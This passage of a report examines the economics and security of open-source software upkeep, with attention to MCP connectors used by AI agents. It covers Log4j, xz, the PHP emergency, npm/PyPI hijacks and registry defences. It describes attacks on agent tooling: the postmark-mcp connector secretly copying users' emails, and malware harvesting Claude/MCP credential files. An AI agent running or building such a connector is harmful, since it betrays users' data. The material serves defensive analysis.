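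In the model, developers first pay to create a package without knowing how good it will be. Each then decides whether to release it. Releasing it carries a fixed cost for packaging, documentation and maintenance, and the reward depends on how many people use it. Users choose a package and then decide whether to work with it directly or through an agent.

In this model, AI makes existing packages easier to build on, so new ones take less work to create. It also reduces maintainers' reward, because they get nothing from people who use their packages through an agent. If a share *s* of use goes through agents, the reward per user is multiplied by 1 − *s*, and so is the number of packages that developers release.

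At 70% agent use, therefore, the number of released packages falls by 70%. With Koren and colleagues' preferred parameter values, their formulas also show average quality falling by about 5% and the overall benefit to users by about 36%, even after counting the convenience of using agents. Cheaper development does little to offset this, because it lowers the cost of creating a package by about 12%, enough to make up for only an 11% fall in the reward.

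To keep as many developers entering as before, people using agents would have to bring maintainers at least 84% as much reward as direct users do. Alternatively, maintainers would have to get 84% of their income from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants or company licences. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies share subscription income with maintainers according to how much their software is used, as music streaming services do with artists.

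Their main example is Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages. Its downloads have risen, but its creator reports that traffic to the documentation has fallen about 40% since early 2023 and revenue has fallen close to 80%. They also cite a study that found activity on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites in places with limited access to the chatbot. Both cases support the idea that AI diverts attention, but neither shows that developers then release fewer packages, and Tailwind may have lost revenue for other reasons.

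The predicted collapse depends heavily on the assumption that agent users bring no reward, but some businesses have found that they do. Bleasel (2026) notes in *The value of open source* that AI tools create more than 60% of new databases at Supabase, an open-source company that sells hosting. Bleasel also takes Anthropic's purchase of Bun, a JavaScript tool with no revenue that Anthropic could have copied for free, as evidence that a maintainer's knowledge can still be valuable. Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026) cites a Linux Foundation study in which 72% of commercial open-source companies reported a net positive effect from AI. These examples are all companies, however, and a volunteer with no product to sell gains nothing when an agent chooses their tool.

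AI can also bring maintainers more help. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Daniel's week* of December 5 that curl will include code from more authors, and more first-time authors, in 2026 than in any earlier year, and attributes the rise to AI tools that give newcomers help and confidence. But maintainers can lose contact with people even as contributions increase. Wasser (2026) reports in *When the Human Disappears* that fifteen maintainers discussed AI for more than two hours at EuroPython 2026 and kept returning to the loss of human connection.

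The argument applies differently to connectors, because their everyday users are agents by design. A person may choose a connector once and afterwards see only the assistant's replies. Connector authors may therefore have had little attention to lose. If so, those without a product or a job in the field would have weak reasons to keep maintaining them.

### Whether AI makes upkeep nearly free

The opposing view is that AI will reduce the cost of upkeep faster than it reduces the rewards. In Koren and colleagues' formula, the number of released packages depends on the reward per user divided by the fixed cost of releasing and maintaining a package. They assume that AI leaves the fixed cost unchanged. If AI cut this cost by 70% as well, the number of packages would not fall.

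There is good evidence that AI reduces the time it takes to write code. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Those who used AI estimated that it roughly halved the time they spent writing code and cut review time by more than 40%. About one in five developers said AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks, but much connector maintenance is simple, such as renaming a field after a service changes its interface.

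Some programmers now rebuild whole products with agents. An employee of the database company Neon copied its web console in about half a day for around $100, according to Bleasel. Another programmer's agents translated the TypeScript compiler from Go into Rust, and the result passes nearly all the official tests. If a small connector's author disappears, an agent could probably write a replacement for far less than $6,000.

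Even a cheap copy needs upkeep. The internet company Cloudflare rebuilt the web framework Next.js as vinext. In vinext's first week, the company behind Next.js reported seven security flaws in it and a security firm found 24, including one that leaked data between users' sessions. Cloudflare's agents now check Next.js for changes every day, so vinext still depends on the Next.js team's work.

Because AI makes code easier to produce, maintainers also have more of it to check. Respondents to the Linux Foundation survey estimated that 25% of the code changes proposed to their projects are low-quality AI output. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the figure was 31%, and 64% of maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews longer, according to Carter's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*. These submissions often look clean but lack proper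 tests or don't fit the rest of the software. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) notes that some would take longer to fix than to rewrite.

Jazzband, a cooperative that maintained 84 Python projects, announced in March 2026 that it would close, and its founder blamed a flood of AI-generated spam, according to acervoni in *The Slopocalypse*.

Better AI has changed the burden on curl without removing it. In 2025 the project received many security reports that AI had made up. These have practically stopped since spring 2026, according to Stenberg (2026, *ignore the slop*), but far more accurate reports have replaced them. About ten arrived each day at one point in October (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*, October 24). The project's key maintainers feel "strained, overloaded", so it now handles minor flaws in public, where more people can help (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor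 curl vulnerabilities in the open*).

Maintainers spend much of their time reviewing bug reports and writing fixes. On 5 November, the curl team received 45 reports from Anthropic's free scanning service. It confirmed five as security flaws, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Some of the suggested fixes were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open on 18 November. No user was known to have run into the problems, so the scan improved curl but also created work that nobody had previously asked the team to do.

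Most connectors are unlikely to face this many reports and contributions. Carter notes that solo developers and small teams often get the time savings from AI, while review pressure falls mainly on large, well-known projects. The maintainer of a connector with no stars may never receive an AI-written contribution. AI could therefore reduce upkeep work for the long tail more clearly than it has for curl, provided that these tools still have maintainers to use it.

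Lower costs don't by themselves give users a reason to pay. If AI cut the invoice connector's upkeep from $6,000 to $600, each firm's share would fall from $2 to 20 cents, but the full $600 would still be twelve times what any one firm gains. The change would matter more to the maintainer, who might do six hours of unpaid work a year but not sixty.

Users could also make their own repairs. Bleasel cites Willison's argument that language models now make it practical for ordinary users to change open-source software. Suppose an agent could keep a firm's own copy of the invoice connector working for $20 a year. Each firm would gain $30 without waiting for anyone else to pay. But the 3,000 firms would spend $60,000 in total on work that one maintainer could do for $6,000, and each would have to check its own version. A firm without programmers might not notice if a repair sent its invoices to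 the wrong account.

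## Log4j and the money that follows a security disaster

People can use free software for years without thinking about its upkeep, until a flaw in a widely used package makes them. The best-known case is Log4j, a package that programs use to record what they do. After its flaw became public in December 2021, companies promised money for open source, as they had after the Heartbleed flaw in 2014. The programming language PHP had a similar emergency in October 2026.

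### How the Log4j flaw arose

Most programs keep a log, a record of events such as sign-ins and errors. Log4j writes these logs for programs written in Java. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a charity that hosts open-source projects. The foundation's president testified to the Senate that it had more than 650,000 contributors (Nalley, 2022, *Responding to and Learning from the Log4Shell Vulnerability*).

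The fullest account of the case is *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel set up to study major security incidents. In July 2013, an outside contributor asked the Log4j team to add a feature for looking up information held elsewhere and supplied the code. The team reviewed the code and accepted it a day later.

The feature was dangerous because programs often log text that strangers supply, such as a username typed into a sign-in page. Certain text in a log message now made Log4j contact another computer and run code from it, so an attacker could take over a server by getting it to log that text.

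An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the problem on 24 November 2021, more than eight years after the team had accepted the code. Within five days the volunteers were reviewing a fix in public, as open-source projects usually do. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a partly obscured picture of a working attack, and the foundation released the fix the next day, earlier than planned. Other researchers then searched Log4j for flaws and found more, so the team published three further updates by 28 December.

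### What the response cost

Few organisations knew where they were using Log4j. Programmers had built it into thousands of other packages, and companies had bought products that contained those packages. The Apache Software Foundation had no list of users, which is normal for free software. Security staff had to search their own systems and then wait for suppliers to update each affected product.

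One US cabinet department told the Board that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks. That is about 16 years of full-time work for one person, or enough to maintain one connector for 550 years at 60 hours a year. The work also delayed other tasks, including repairs to other flaws.

The attacks did less damage than many experts had predicted. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second, but by July 2022 the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. The Board had limited evidence, because many organisations don't record such attacks and reporting is mostly voluntary. The emergency work may have prevented much of the harm.

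In February 2022, Nalley told the Senate that users were still downloading flawed versions of Log4j 10,000 times an hour, according to ASIS International's *The Aftermath of Log4Shell*. The article equates this with 30% of all Java downloads, but the correct figure is almost certainly 30% of Log4j downloads. Sonatype, which runs the main Java package repository, put the share at 13% in 2024, almost three years after the fix. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

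### Whether money would have prevented it

Many people concluded that Log4j failed because nobody paid for it. Healthcare Dive reported that Senator Alex Padilla asked at the Senate hearing whether large companies were free riding on open-source contributors. The maintainers were unpaid. One of them, Ralph Goers, had a full-time job as a software architect and worked on Log4j in his spare time.

But Log4j belonged to an established foundation with clear procedures for testing and approving code, and the team followed them in 2013, so it was not a neglected project. Nalley testified that no automated tool on the market would have caught the flaw, according to SC Media's *Apache head*.

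The Board concluded that someone who understood the new feature's security risks could have found the problem in a focused review, but that the volunteers did not have the resources for one. The developers told the Board that an extensive audit might have found it.

Such a review would have cost $3,200 if an expert charged $200 an hour and needed two days. But nobody knew in 2013 which change was dangerous, so the project would have needed a similar review of every important change. With 50 such changes a year, eight years of reviews would have cost about $1.3 million. That is still less than the cabinet department's response alone, which cost $3.3 million at $100 an hour. But funders would also have had to pick Log4j out of thousands of packages, and covering 1,000 packages in the same way would have cost $160 million a year.

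Money could also have paid for removing the feature. One maintainer, Volkan Yazıcı, wrote during the emergency that the team disliked it but had kept it to avoid breaking existing programs. Finding the people who still used it and helping them change is slow work that volunteers have little reason to do.

Paying for a faster repair would probably have achieved less. The volunteers released a fix 16 days after the first report, and most of the cost came afterwards, as users searched for Log4j and replaced it. The Board points out that users would have faced the same work if somebody had found the flaw earlier in a published version. The best time to spend money was therefore before the 2013 release, when nobody had a particular reason to worry about Log4j.

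### The xz backdoor

Lack of support was a more direct factor in the case of xz, a free file-compression program that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In 2022 several people, who investigators now suspect were using false identities, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to share control. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited his work on xz. Meanwhile, a contributor using the name Jia Tan had been sending useful changes, and Collin gradually gave this person the power to publish releases.

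In early 2024 Jia Tan published two versions of xz with a backdoor, hidden code that would have let an attacker run commands on some servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that signing in to a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and disclosed the backdoor on 29 March. It had mostly reached test editions of Linux, so it did little damage.

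The Log4j volunteers had made an honest mistake that a security expert could have corrected. Collin needed relief from the work, and the attacker offered it. A grant could have paid for time off or for a second maintainer whom the funder had vetted. But a helpful stranger can also deceive a well-paid maintainer, so shared control may matter as much as pay. At the Apache Software Foundation, a project's management committee votes on each release, which makes it hard for a newcomer to publish one alone, although the voters could still miss well-hidden malicious code.

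### What companies paid after Heartbleed and Log4j

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. It let strangers read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. When researchers disclosed it in April 2014, OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

Less than three weeks later, the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for important open-source projects. About a dozen technology companies each pledged $100,000 a year for at least three years, or more than $3 million in total. The first grants paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. They also supported software that keeps computers' clocks accurate and OpenSSH, which secures remote sign-ins.

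The money lasted longer than the news coverage and reached projects that had not had a disaster of their own, though these were already known to be essential. When the Log4j flaw became public more than seven years after Heartbleed, volunteers were still maintaining the package without a budget for security reviews. By then the Linux Foundation had replaced the initiative with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which works on the same problem.

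Log4j led to a much larger proposal in May 2022, when the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF presented a ten-part plan in Washington that would cost about $150 million over two years. Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware together pledged about $30 million at the start, a fifth of the total. It is unclear how much of the rest arrived.

Even full funding would have left most projects out. The plan included paying for outside audits of up to 200 critical components a year. At that rate, auditing the 25,423 connectors listed in the official MCP registry in August 2026 would take 127 years. The planners had good reason to start with the most critical software, since a flaw there harms the most people.

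### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP, a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites, received some money before its emergency, so it offers evidence of what early funding can do. In 2024 the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public funder, paid for PHP's first outside security audit in years. The auditors found 27 flaws, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*.

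A developer contracted by the nonprofit PHP Foundation to help with repairs noticed signs of another flaw while fixing a reported one, according to the foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). If a web request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave data half-written and later treat it as complete. Nobody had yet found a way to exploit this flaw, and others seemed more urgent.

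PHP's security team worked out several repairs. One would break existing programs, another would create a new way to crash servers, and a third would require changes to many extensions that other people maintain. The team decided by consensus and could not agree, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation later called the delay a "structural failure" and blamed both how the team made decisions and its lack of resources. The early money had helped to uncover the flaw, but in 2024 nobody could finish the repair. More staff would have eased the shortage of time but not the disagreement. The team has since begun to allow majority decisions.

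On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif showed that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on a server. OpenAI reported the same cause that day. The foundation then made the repair its top priority and had several people working on it full time. PHP released fixes for this flaw and a related one on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report.

The foundation says its funding made the full-time work possible. The PHP Architect podcast episode *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks* also presents existing funding as the reason PHP was ready. Both are appeals for more money, and a proven attack would have made the work more urgent regardless of funding. Still, volunteers with other jobs could hardly have spent ten weeks on the problem, including nights and weekends.

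The release was chaotic. News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, and Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026). The foundation brought the release forward by a day. *What is PHP and why did it take government websites offline?* (Marchandon, 2026) reported that government websites across Europe went offline while operators installed the fixes. By the end of the month, operators had largely averted a wave of mass hacks, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026).

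There was so little visible damage that people disagreed about how serious the emergency had been. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of which remained because an October repair was incomplete.

### The funding debate after PHP

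The emergency drew attention to how few people look after PHP. Elizabeth Barron, the PHP Foundation's executive director, told Reuters that it had 14 mostly part-time contractors and that she was its only full-time employee (*PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with one full-time staff member, director says*, The Kathmandu Post, 2026). Hamerel argued in *Who Keeps the Web Running?* (2026) that PHP's collective model would survive only with proper funding.

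The foundation received $730,534 in 2025. Bergmann (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty Is Written in PHP*, compares this with the €108 million that Germany is spending over four years to move federal websites onto a system written in PHP. The German money pays for the websites rather than for PHP, and Bergmann does not claim the comparison proves that PHP deserves more. The comparison does show that a government can depend on free software in a large project without having to budget for the software's upkeep.

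Small donors cannot easily fill the gap. The foundation's donation page on Open Collective listed about 800 donors under a plan starting at $5 a month and about 70 under one starting at $100. If all of them paid the minimum for a year, they would give about $134,000, less than a fifth of the foundation's 2025 income. Most of the money therefore probably comes from larger sponsors and grants, each of which can end with a single decision.

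Some recent support is short-term. In May 2026, five months before the emergency, the foundation announced a security team funded by a grant from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation programme. The grant pays for one full-time post for six months, along with other work, according to Laravel News' *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team*. A temporary post can clear a backlog, but new reports keep arriving. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

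The same grant also helped projects beyond PHP itself. By June the new team had spoken to 35 maintainers of other PHP projects and shared hundreds of possible flaws with them, according to the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026). A foundation that already knows its neighbouring projects can therefore help some that have not failed. The maintainers still have to find time to check the possible flaws and fix the real ones. It is too early to know how much new money the October emergency will bring, or how long the money will last.

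### What carries over to connectors

Log4j was obscure but used almost everywhere, whereas most connectors are obscure and have few users. A failure in one of them is unlikely to lead to a Senate hearing or a new fund. Suppose that 1,000 connectors, each with 30 users, fail over several years and that each user loses $500. Each failure costs $15,000, and together they cost $15 million. Funders who respond to disasters would not notice any of these failures, even though the combined loss would justify substantial spending on maintenance.

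The SDKs and common packages inside connectors are more like Log4j. A flaw in one of them could affect thousands of connectors at once and would probably attract money and engineers quickly. The flawed template settings in Kraishan's census are a small example.

But repairing a shared package does not repair the connectors that contain it. Many connectors pin their dependencies to a particular version, so each needs its own update, and one without a maintainer won't get it. Besides funding the shared package, somebody would have to pay to update abandoned connectors or to find and warn their users.

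The problem is worse for local connectors because no operator can update them for everyone. Security staff may have as much trouble finding old copies of them as they had finding Log4j.

The xz case may be the closer parallel for a small connector. A tired maintainer may welcome a stranger's offer to take over, and few people who could object are watching. Most connectors have too few users to justify the two years or more that Jia Tan spent gaining Collin's trust. But an attacker might need far less time to win over the author of a forgotten connector, which may have access to a company's files, email or accounts.

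## What npm and PyPI show about abandoned and hijacked packages

Many connectors are packages on npm or PyPI, and most depend on other packages there. Both registries have failed repeatedly. Researchers have measured how often maintainers leave, how far the effects of a hijacked account can spread, and how well the registries' defences work.

### How one install brings in dozens of packages

A package lists its direct dependencies, usually with a range of acceptable versions for each. When a user installs a connector, the installer downloads a version in each range, often the newest, then does the same for those packages' own dependencies until nothing is missing. If a connector has three dependencies, each of these has three of its own, and each of those has three more, the user gets 39 packages besides the connector.

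*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) traced these chains through 676,539 npm packages, using data up to April 2018. The average package had 2.8 direct dependencies, but installing it meant relying on about 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. For PyPI, *PyPitfall* (2025) reports an average of 2.6 direct and 129.6 indirect dependencies. The indirect count includes the same package each time it appears in a chain, so it isn't comparable with the npm figure.

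Every package in a JavaScript program runs with the program's full permissions, so a package that only formats dates inside an invoice connector could read the connector's key to the accounting service. Developers can use a lock file to record the exact version of every dependency. This keeps out malicious new releases, but also security fixes, until somebody updates the file.

### How few accounts reach most packages

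Zimmermann and colleagues defined a maintainer's reach as the number of packages that depend, directly or indirectly, on anything the maintainer can publish. In 2018, 391 maintainers each reached more than 10,000 packages, up from 59 in 2015. The researchers also selected accounts one at a time, each time choosing the one that added the most packages to the group's combined reach. The first 20 accounts, out of 199,327, together reached more than half of npm. Reach shows how far a malicious release could spread, but many of the packages it counts have few users.

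Concentration also makes defence cheaper. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that vetting about 140 maintainers could halve the risk from hijacked accounts.

The closest recent measurement covers PyPI. Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, examined 718,750 packages in February 2026. They gave each package a score from 0 to 10 for its recent maintenance activity and calculated the effect of a change in that score as

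impact = change in score × *d*,

where *d* is the number of packages that depend on it directly or indirectly, plus the package itself. They compared two extremes, in which scores rose to 10 or fell to 0. In both cases 730 packages, or 0.1% of the total, accounted for at least 80% of the impact.

Of these 730 packages, 311 (42.6%) had a single maintainer. The study assumes one maintainer for any code repository that an individual owns, so some of the 311 may have regular helpers. On npm, Open Source Security (2025) found that about half of the 13,000 packages with more than a million downloads a month had one maintainer.

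A funder who ranked packages by this kind of impact would fund the common packages inside connectors but hardly any connectors, because agents call connectors directly and other packages rarely need to include them. For most connectors, *d* would be 1, even if thousands of people used them.

### How often maintainers leave

Estimates of abandonment depend on the definition. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) counted a package as abandoned if it had no release in the previous 12 months, a definition that covered about 496,000 of 801,000 npm packages. By the paper's own account, this definition is too broad, because some small packages are finished and need no changes.

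Miller's doctoral dissertation, *Supporting the Sustainable Use of Open Source Software* (2026), uses a stricter definition. Miller counted a package as abandoned if its maintainers had said so, for example by archiving the repository or putting a notice at the top of its documentation. She also counted packages whose activity stopped abruptly, meaning they had at least ten recorded actions a year for two years or more and then none for two years.

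She applied this test to 28,100 npm packages that had at least 10,000 downloads in some month between 2015 and 2020. Maintainers abandoned 4,108 of them, or 15%, during those six years. The true share is probably higher, because the test missed projects that faded slowly and could detect a sudden stop only in the middle two years. The abandoned packages had about as many stars and peak downloads as the others, so users could not have avoided the problem by choosing popular packages.

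Miller left out little-used packages and 7,124 others with very little activity. Her figure therefore does not describe the long tail, where she suggests abandonment may be more common.

### How users respond to abandonment

Miller estimates that 78,023 active projects on GitHub depended directly on one of the abandoned packages when its maintainers left. In a sample of 2,288 such projects, only 18% had removed the package by September 2023, after an average of 13.5 months. A similar share of developers, 17%, installed an ordinary update that required manual work, but developers installed 44% of security fixes that required it.

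At any given time, projects were 1.58 times as likely to remove an abandoned package when its maintainers had announced the abandonment as when they had stopped without notice (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98). Some notices may also have suggested a replacement, which would make removal easier. A departing maintainer can write a notice in a few minutes.

Not all abandonment matters to users. Miller interviewed 22 developers, who, when judging whether it mattered, considered how important the package's function was, how deeply they had built it into their code, whether good alternatives existed, and whether outside changes would soon force them to act. A connector is often easy to remove, since a user may only need to change an entry in a configuration file. But outside changes are unusually likely to affect it, so its users may have less time to react than users of a package that formats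 text.

Miller also questions whether maintaining every popular package is the best use of money. On average, only 19 active projects depended directly on each abandoned package. If each project needs four hours at $100 an hour to switch to something else, moving all 19 would cost $7,600 once, while maintaining the package might cost $6,000 every year. This comparison leaves out private software and indirect users, so it will not hold for every package. But for a little-known connector with a good alternative, helping users switch may be cheaper than paying a new maintainer.

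Somebody still has to write the migration guide, so a smaller free-rider problem remains. Miller suggests that AI agents could draft these guides or carry out the switch, which would make abandonment less disruptive even if maintainers keep leaving.

### left-pad and the withdrawal of code

In March 2016 the messaging company Kik wanted the package name "kik", which belonged to the programmer Azer Koçulu. npm's staff transferred the name to the company against his wishes. He responded by withdrawing more than 250 packages from the registry, including left-pad, a few lines of code that add characters to the start of text.

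Many packages depended on left-pad, often through several others, so builds failed around the world when installers could no longer find it. Another developer published a replacement within minutes, but some packages required the exact version that Koçulu had removed. npm restored that version about two and a half hours after the failures began.

Paying for upkeep would not have prevented this, because left-pad needed almost no upkeep and the dispute was about a name. Koçulu lacked a way to settle the dispute that he would accept. npm also had no limit on withdrawing code that others used, though it introduced one within days. The episode may also have changed programmers' habits, since Zimmermann and colleagues found that growth in dependencies per package slowed around 2016.

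npm's limit protects users of local connectors, whose code it stores. It does nothing for remote connectors, and the official MCP registry could not restore one, because it holds only descriptions.

### event-stream and the helpful stranger

Dominic Tarr had written event-stream, a popular package for handling streams of data, but no longer used it. In 2018 a stranger offered to take over, and Tarr gave them the right to publish new versions. The new maintainer added a dependency that later contained hidden code for stealing cryptocurrency from users of a particular digital wallet. Programmers discovered the code in November.

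Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that event-stream reached 5,466 other packages. Another 1,165 packages reached at least as many, so the attacker could have found many similar targets.

Tarr earned nothing from the package and had little reason to spend time on it. Payment might have kept him involved, but a trustworthy successor would have solved the maintenance problem more directly. The case resembles the later xz attack, except that Tarr gave up control without years of pressure.

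*An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) recommends community organisations whose volunteers adopt abandoned packages. Such groups can spare a departing maintainer from vetting a stranger, but they need support themselves. Jazzband, the Python cooperative that decided to close, did this work. Miller adds that projects often find new maintainers among people who contribute code. Some projects now refuse outside contributions because of low-quality AI submissions, which saves time but may leave them without a new maintainer.

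### Stolen credentials and the npm worms

In September 2025 a maintainer known as Qix answered an email that appeared to come from npm's support staff. The sender took over Qix's npm account and published malicious versions of popular packages, according to Snyk's *npm Supply Chain Attack via Open Source maintainer compromise* (2025).

Later that month a worm called Shai-Hulud automated this kind of attack. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and publishing keys. It then used the keys to release infected versions of the developer's own packages, which spread it to the people who installed them. A second wave in November used more than 350 maintainer accounts, according to BeyondMachines. Counts of the packages it infected range from 492 to 1,000.

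Attacks continued in 2026. The table combines cases from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026), and Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks.

| Date in 2026 | First packages affected | How the attackers got in | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | LiteLLM and telnyx, on PyPI | Stolen publishing credentials | 4 malicious releases |
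| 31 March | axios, used for web requests | The lead maintainer's npm account | 2 malicious releases |
| 11 May | TanStack, a set of tools for web applications | Weaknesses in the project's automated build system | 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages in a day, plus some on PyPI |
| 19 May | @antv, used for charts | A maintainer's npm account | 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour |
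| 1 June | Red Hat's cloud packages | An employee's GitHub account | At least 32 packages |
| 4 August | keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache | A maintainer's GitHub account | Hundreds of packages |

LiteLLM lets a program use language models from many companies through one interface. Users downloaded its malicious releases about 119,000 times before PyPI blocked them. Some 40 to 50% of installs did not specify a version, so they could take whichever was newest. Unit 42 reports that the May attack that began with TanStack also reached the official JavaScript client of the AI company Mistral.

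Microsoft (2026) found that the @antv attack spread through dependencies to echarts-for-react, a chart package that Unit 42 says has about 1.1 million weekly downloads.

In these cases the maintainers mostly lacked security controls. Some needed a login that a fake website could not capture, others needed publishing keys that expired quickly, and TanStack needed a build system that outsiders could not influence. Paying maintainers doesn't remove the problem, since Red Hat and Mistral have paid staff and still had malicious releases, but volunteers have less time to set up these defences.

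Attackers have also started to look for agents' credentials. In April 2026, malware in four packages for the business software company SAP collected configuration files for Claude and MCP, according to Unit 42. An unrelated package on the same computer can therefore steal the keys in these files from a connector's users, even if the connector's maintainer has done everything right.

### The postmark-mcp case

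The first widely reported malicious connector was postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. The company behind Postmark had not published it. The first fifteen versions worked as described, but the sixteenth, released in September 2025, secretly sent a copy of every email to an outside address. Koi Security exposed the change about a week later. The publisher then removed the package from npm, but copies already installed could continue leaking email.

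The package had roughly 1,500 downloads a week, far fewer than axios or TanStack, but it could expose each user's password resets, invoices and private messages. The attacker was the package's own publisher, so he or she did not need to steal an account or persuade a tired maintainer to hand over control. Funding for upkeep or a stronger login would not have helped. Postmark's customers needed a reliable way to tell an official connector from a stranger's, and a check of each new version.

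Popular packages have many more people watching them. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks on npm and PyPI between 2018 and 2026 that used stolen credentials. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A week is long by comparison, and a tool with fewer users probably has fewer people who would notice a change, but one connector can't establish a pattern.

Koi Security could compare the versions that npm had stored. But if a remote connector's tool definitions change without notice, there may be no earlier version to compare them with, because the MCP registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions, as Kraishan points out.

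### What npm and PyPI changed

Both registries now require two-factor login for many or all publishers, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in to those accounts. npm began with the maintainers of its most used packages in 2022, and PyPI has required it from all users since January 2024. Attackers can still use a fake website to trick someone into typing a temporary code, but physical security keys and similar methods prevent this by checking the website's address. By the end of 2025, more than 52% of PyPI's active users had such a method (PyPI, 2025).

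Trusted publishing removes the long-lived key that worms look for. The maintainer tells the registry which automated build system may release the package, and that system receives a short-lived credential. npm introduced this in July 2025 and automatically adds a provenance attestation, a signed record of the source code and build process (GitHub, 2025). On PyPI, more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025. That is about 7% of the 742,762 packages that Tsakpinis and colleagues found in February 2026, but these projects made more than 20% of all uploads in 2025.

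Popular packages have adopted provenance faster than others. Santos-Grueiro found it in 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of a random group. The random group included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, and most candidates didn't meet that requirement, so the share across all of npm is probably much lower.

PyPI can also quarantine a suspicious project, which stops people from installing it while staff investigate. In 2025, with one full-time safety employee and a few volunteers, PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports and closed 66% within four hours and 92% within a day, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. Since July 2026 it has refused new files for releases more than 14 days old, so an attacker cannot add malware to an old, trusted version. *A quote from Seth Larson* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the announcement.

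npm added several defences in 2026. With staged publishing, introduced in May, a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second login step. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends combining it with trusted publishing, so that the build system can prepare a release but a person must approve it. Important accounts also become read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address, and version 12 of npm's installer stops packages from running scripts during installation by default, as Ose and Steindler (2026) explain.

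According to InfoQ (2026), the moderate changes apply automatically, but maintainers have to opt in to the strongest ones, staged publishing and trusted publishing. Maintainers with little time are less likely to do so, and those who have left will not.

### Which failures the controls cannot stop

A provenance attestation shows where a package was built, so it doesn't help if an attacker controls the build. The TanStack attackers took over the project's build process, so their malicious releases had valid attestations. The malicious Red Hat packages also had valid attestations. In a census of npm malware up to September 2026, Santos-Grueiro found 119 malicious versions that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishing systems.

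Missing provenance is also an unreliable warning. pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has an optional setting that blocks a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than an earlier release's. When Santos-Grueiro applied this rule to the 41 malicious releases, it caught 17, and the attackers could have avoided the block in 15 of those cases by adding evidence of their own. The rule can only catch releases from packages that have published such evidence before, and in the larger census, only 17.5% of attacked packages had.

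The setting can also block security fixes. In 2023 a maintainer of semver, a package with about a billion weekly downloads, manually published a security fix for an older version. Newer versions already had provenance, so pnpm treats the fix as a possible hijacking. That release caused 14 of the 16 failures when Santos-Grueiro tried to install the 1,000 most popular npm packages with the setting on.

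Waiting worked better in the same tests. Refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. But a delay also holds back urgent fixes. It helps only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime, and a one-day wait would not have protected users of postmark-mcp.

Login and publishing controls would not have stopped the event-stream attack either. Tarr gave the stranger permission to publish, and a new maintainer can pass every login check and set up trusted publishing. Staged publishing would help only if a second person had to approve the release, and many packages have only one maintainer.

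None of these controls repairs an abandoned package. PyPI lets maintainers mark a project as archived and passes that status to installers, which can warn users. Given Miller's finding about notices, this simple measure could help many people move away sooner. But it works only if maintainers announce that they are leaving, which publishers in the official MCP registry seldom do.

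## How registries decide which tools to list

Whoever runs a catalogue of connectors decides how much to check each one before listing it. The official MCP Registry lists almost anything. Software companies run smaller catalogues with stricter entry rules, and some employers keep private lists of approved tools. Linux distributions such as Debian use an older method, in which somebody other than the author takes responsibility for each program.

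### How a connector enters the official registry

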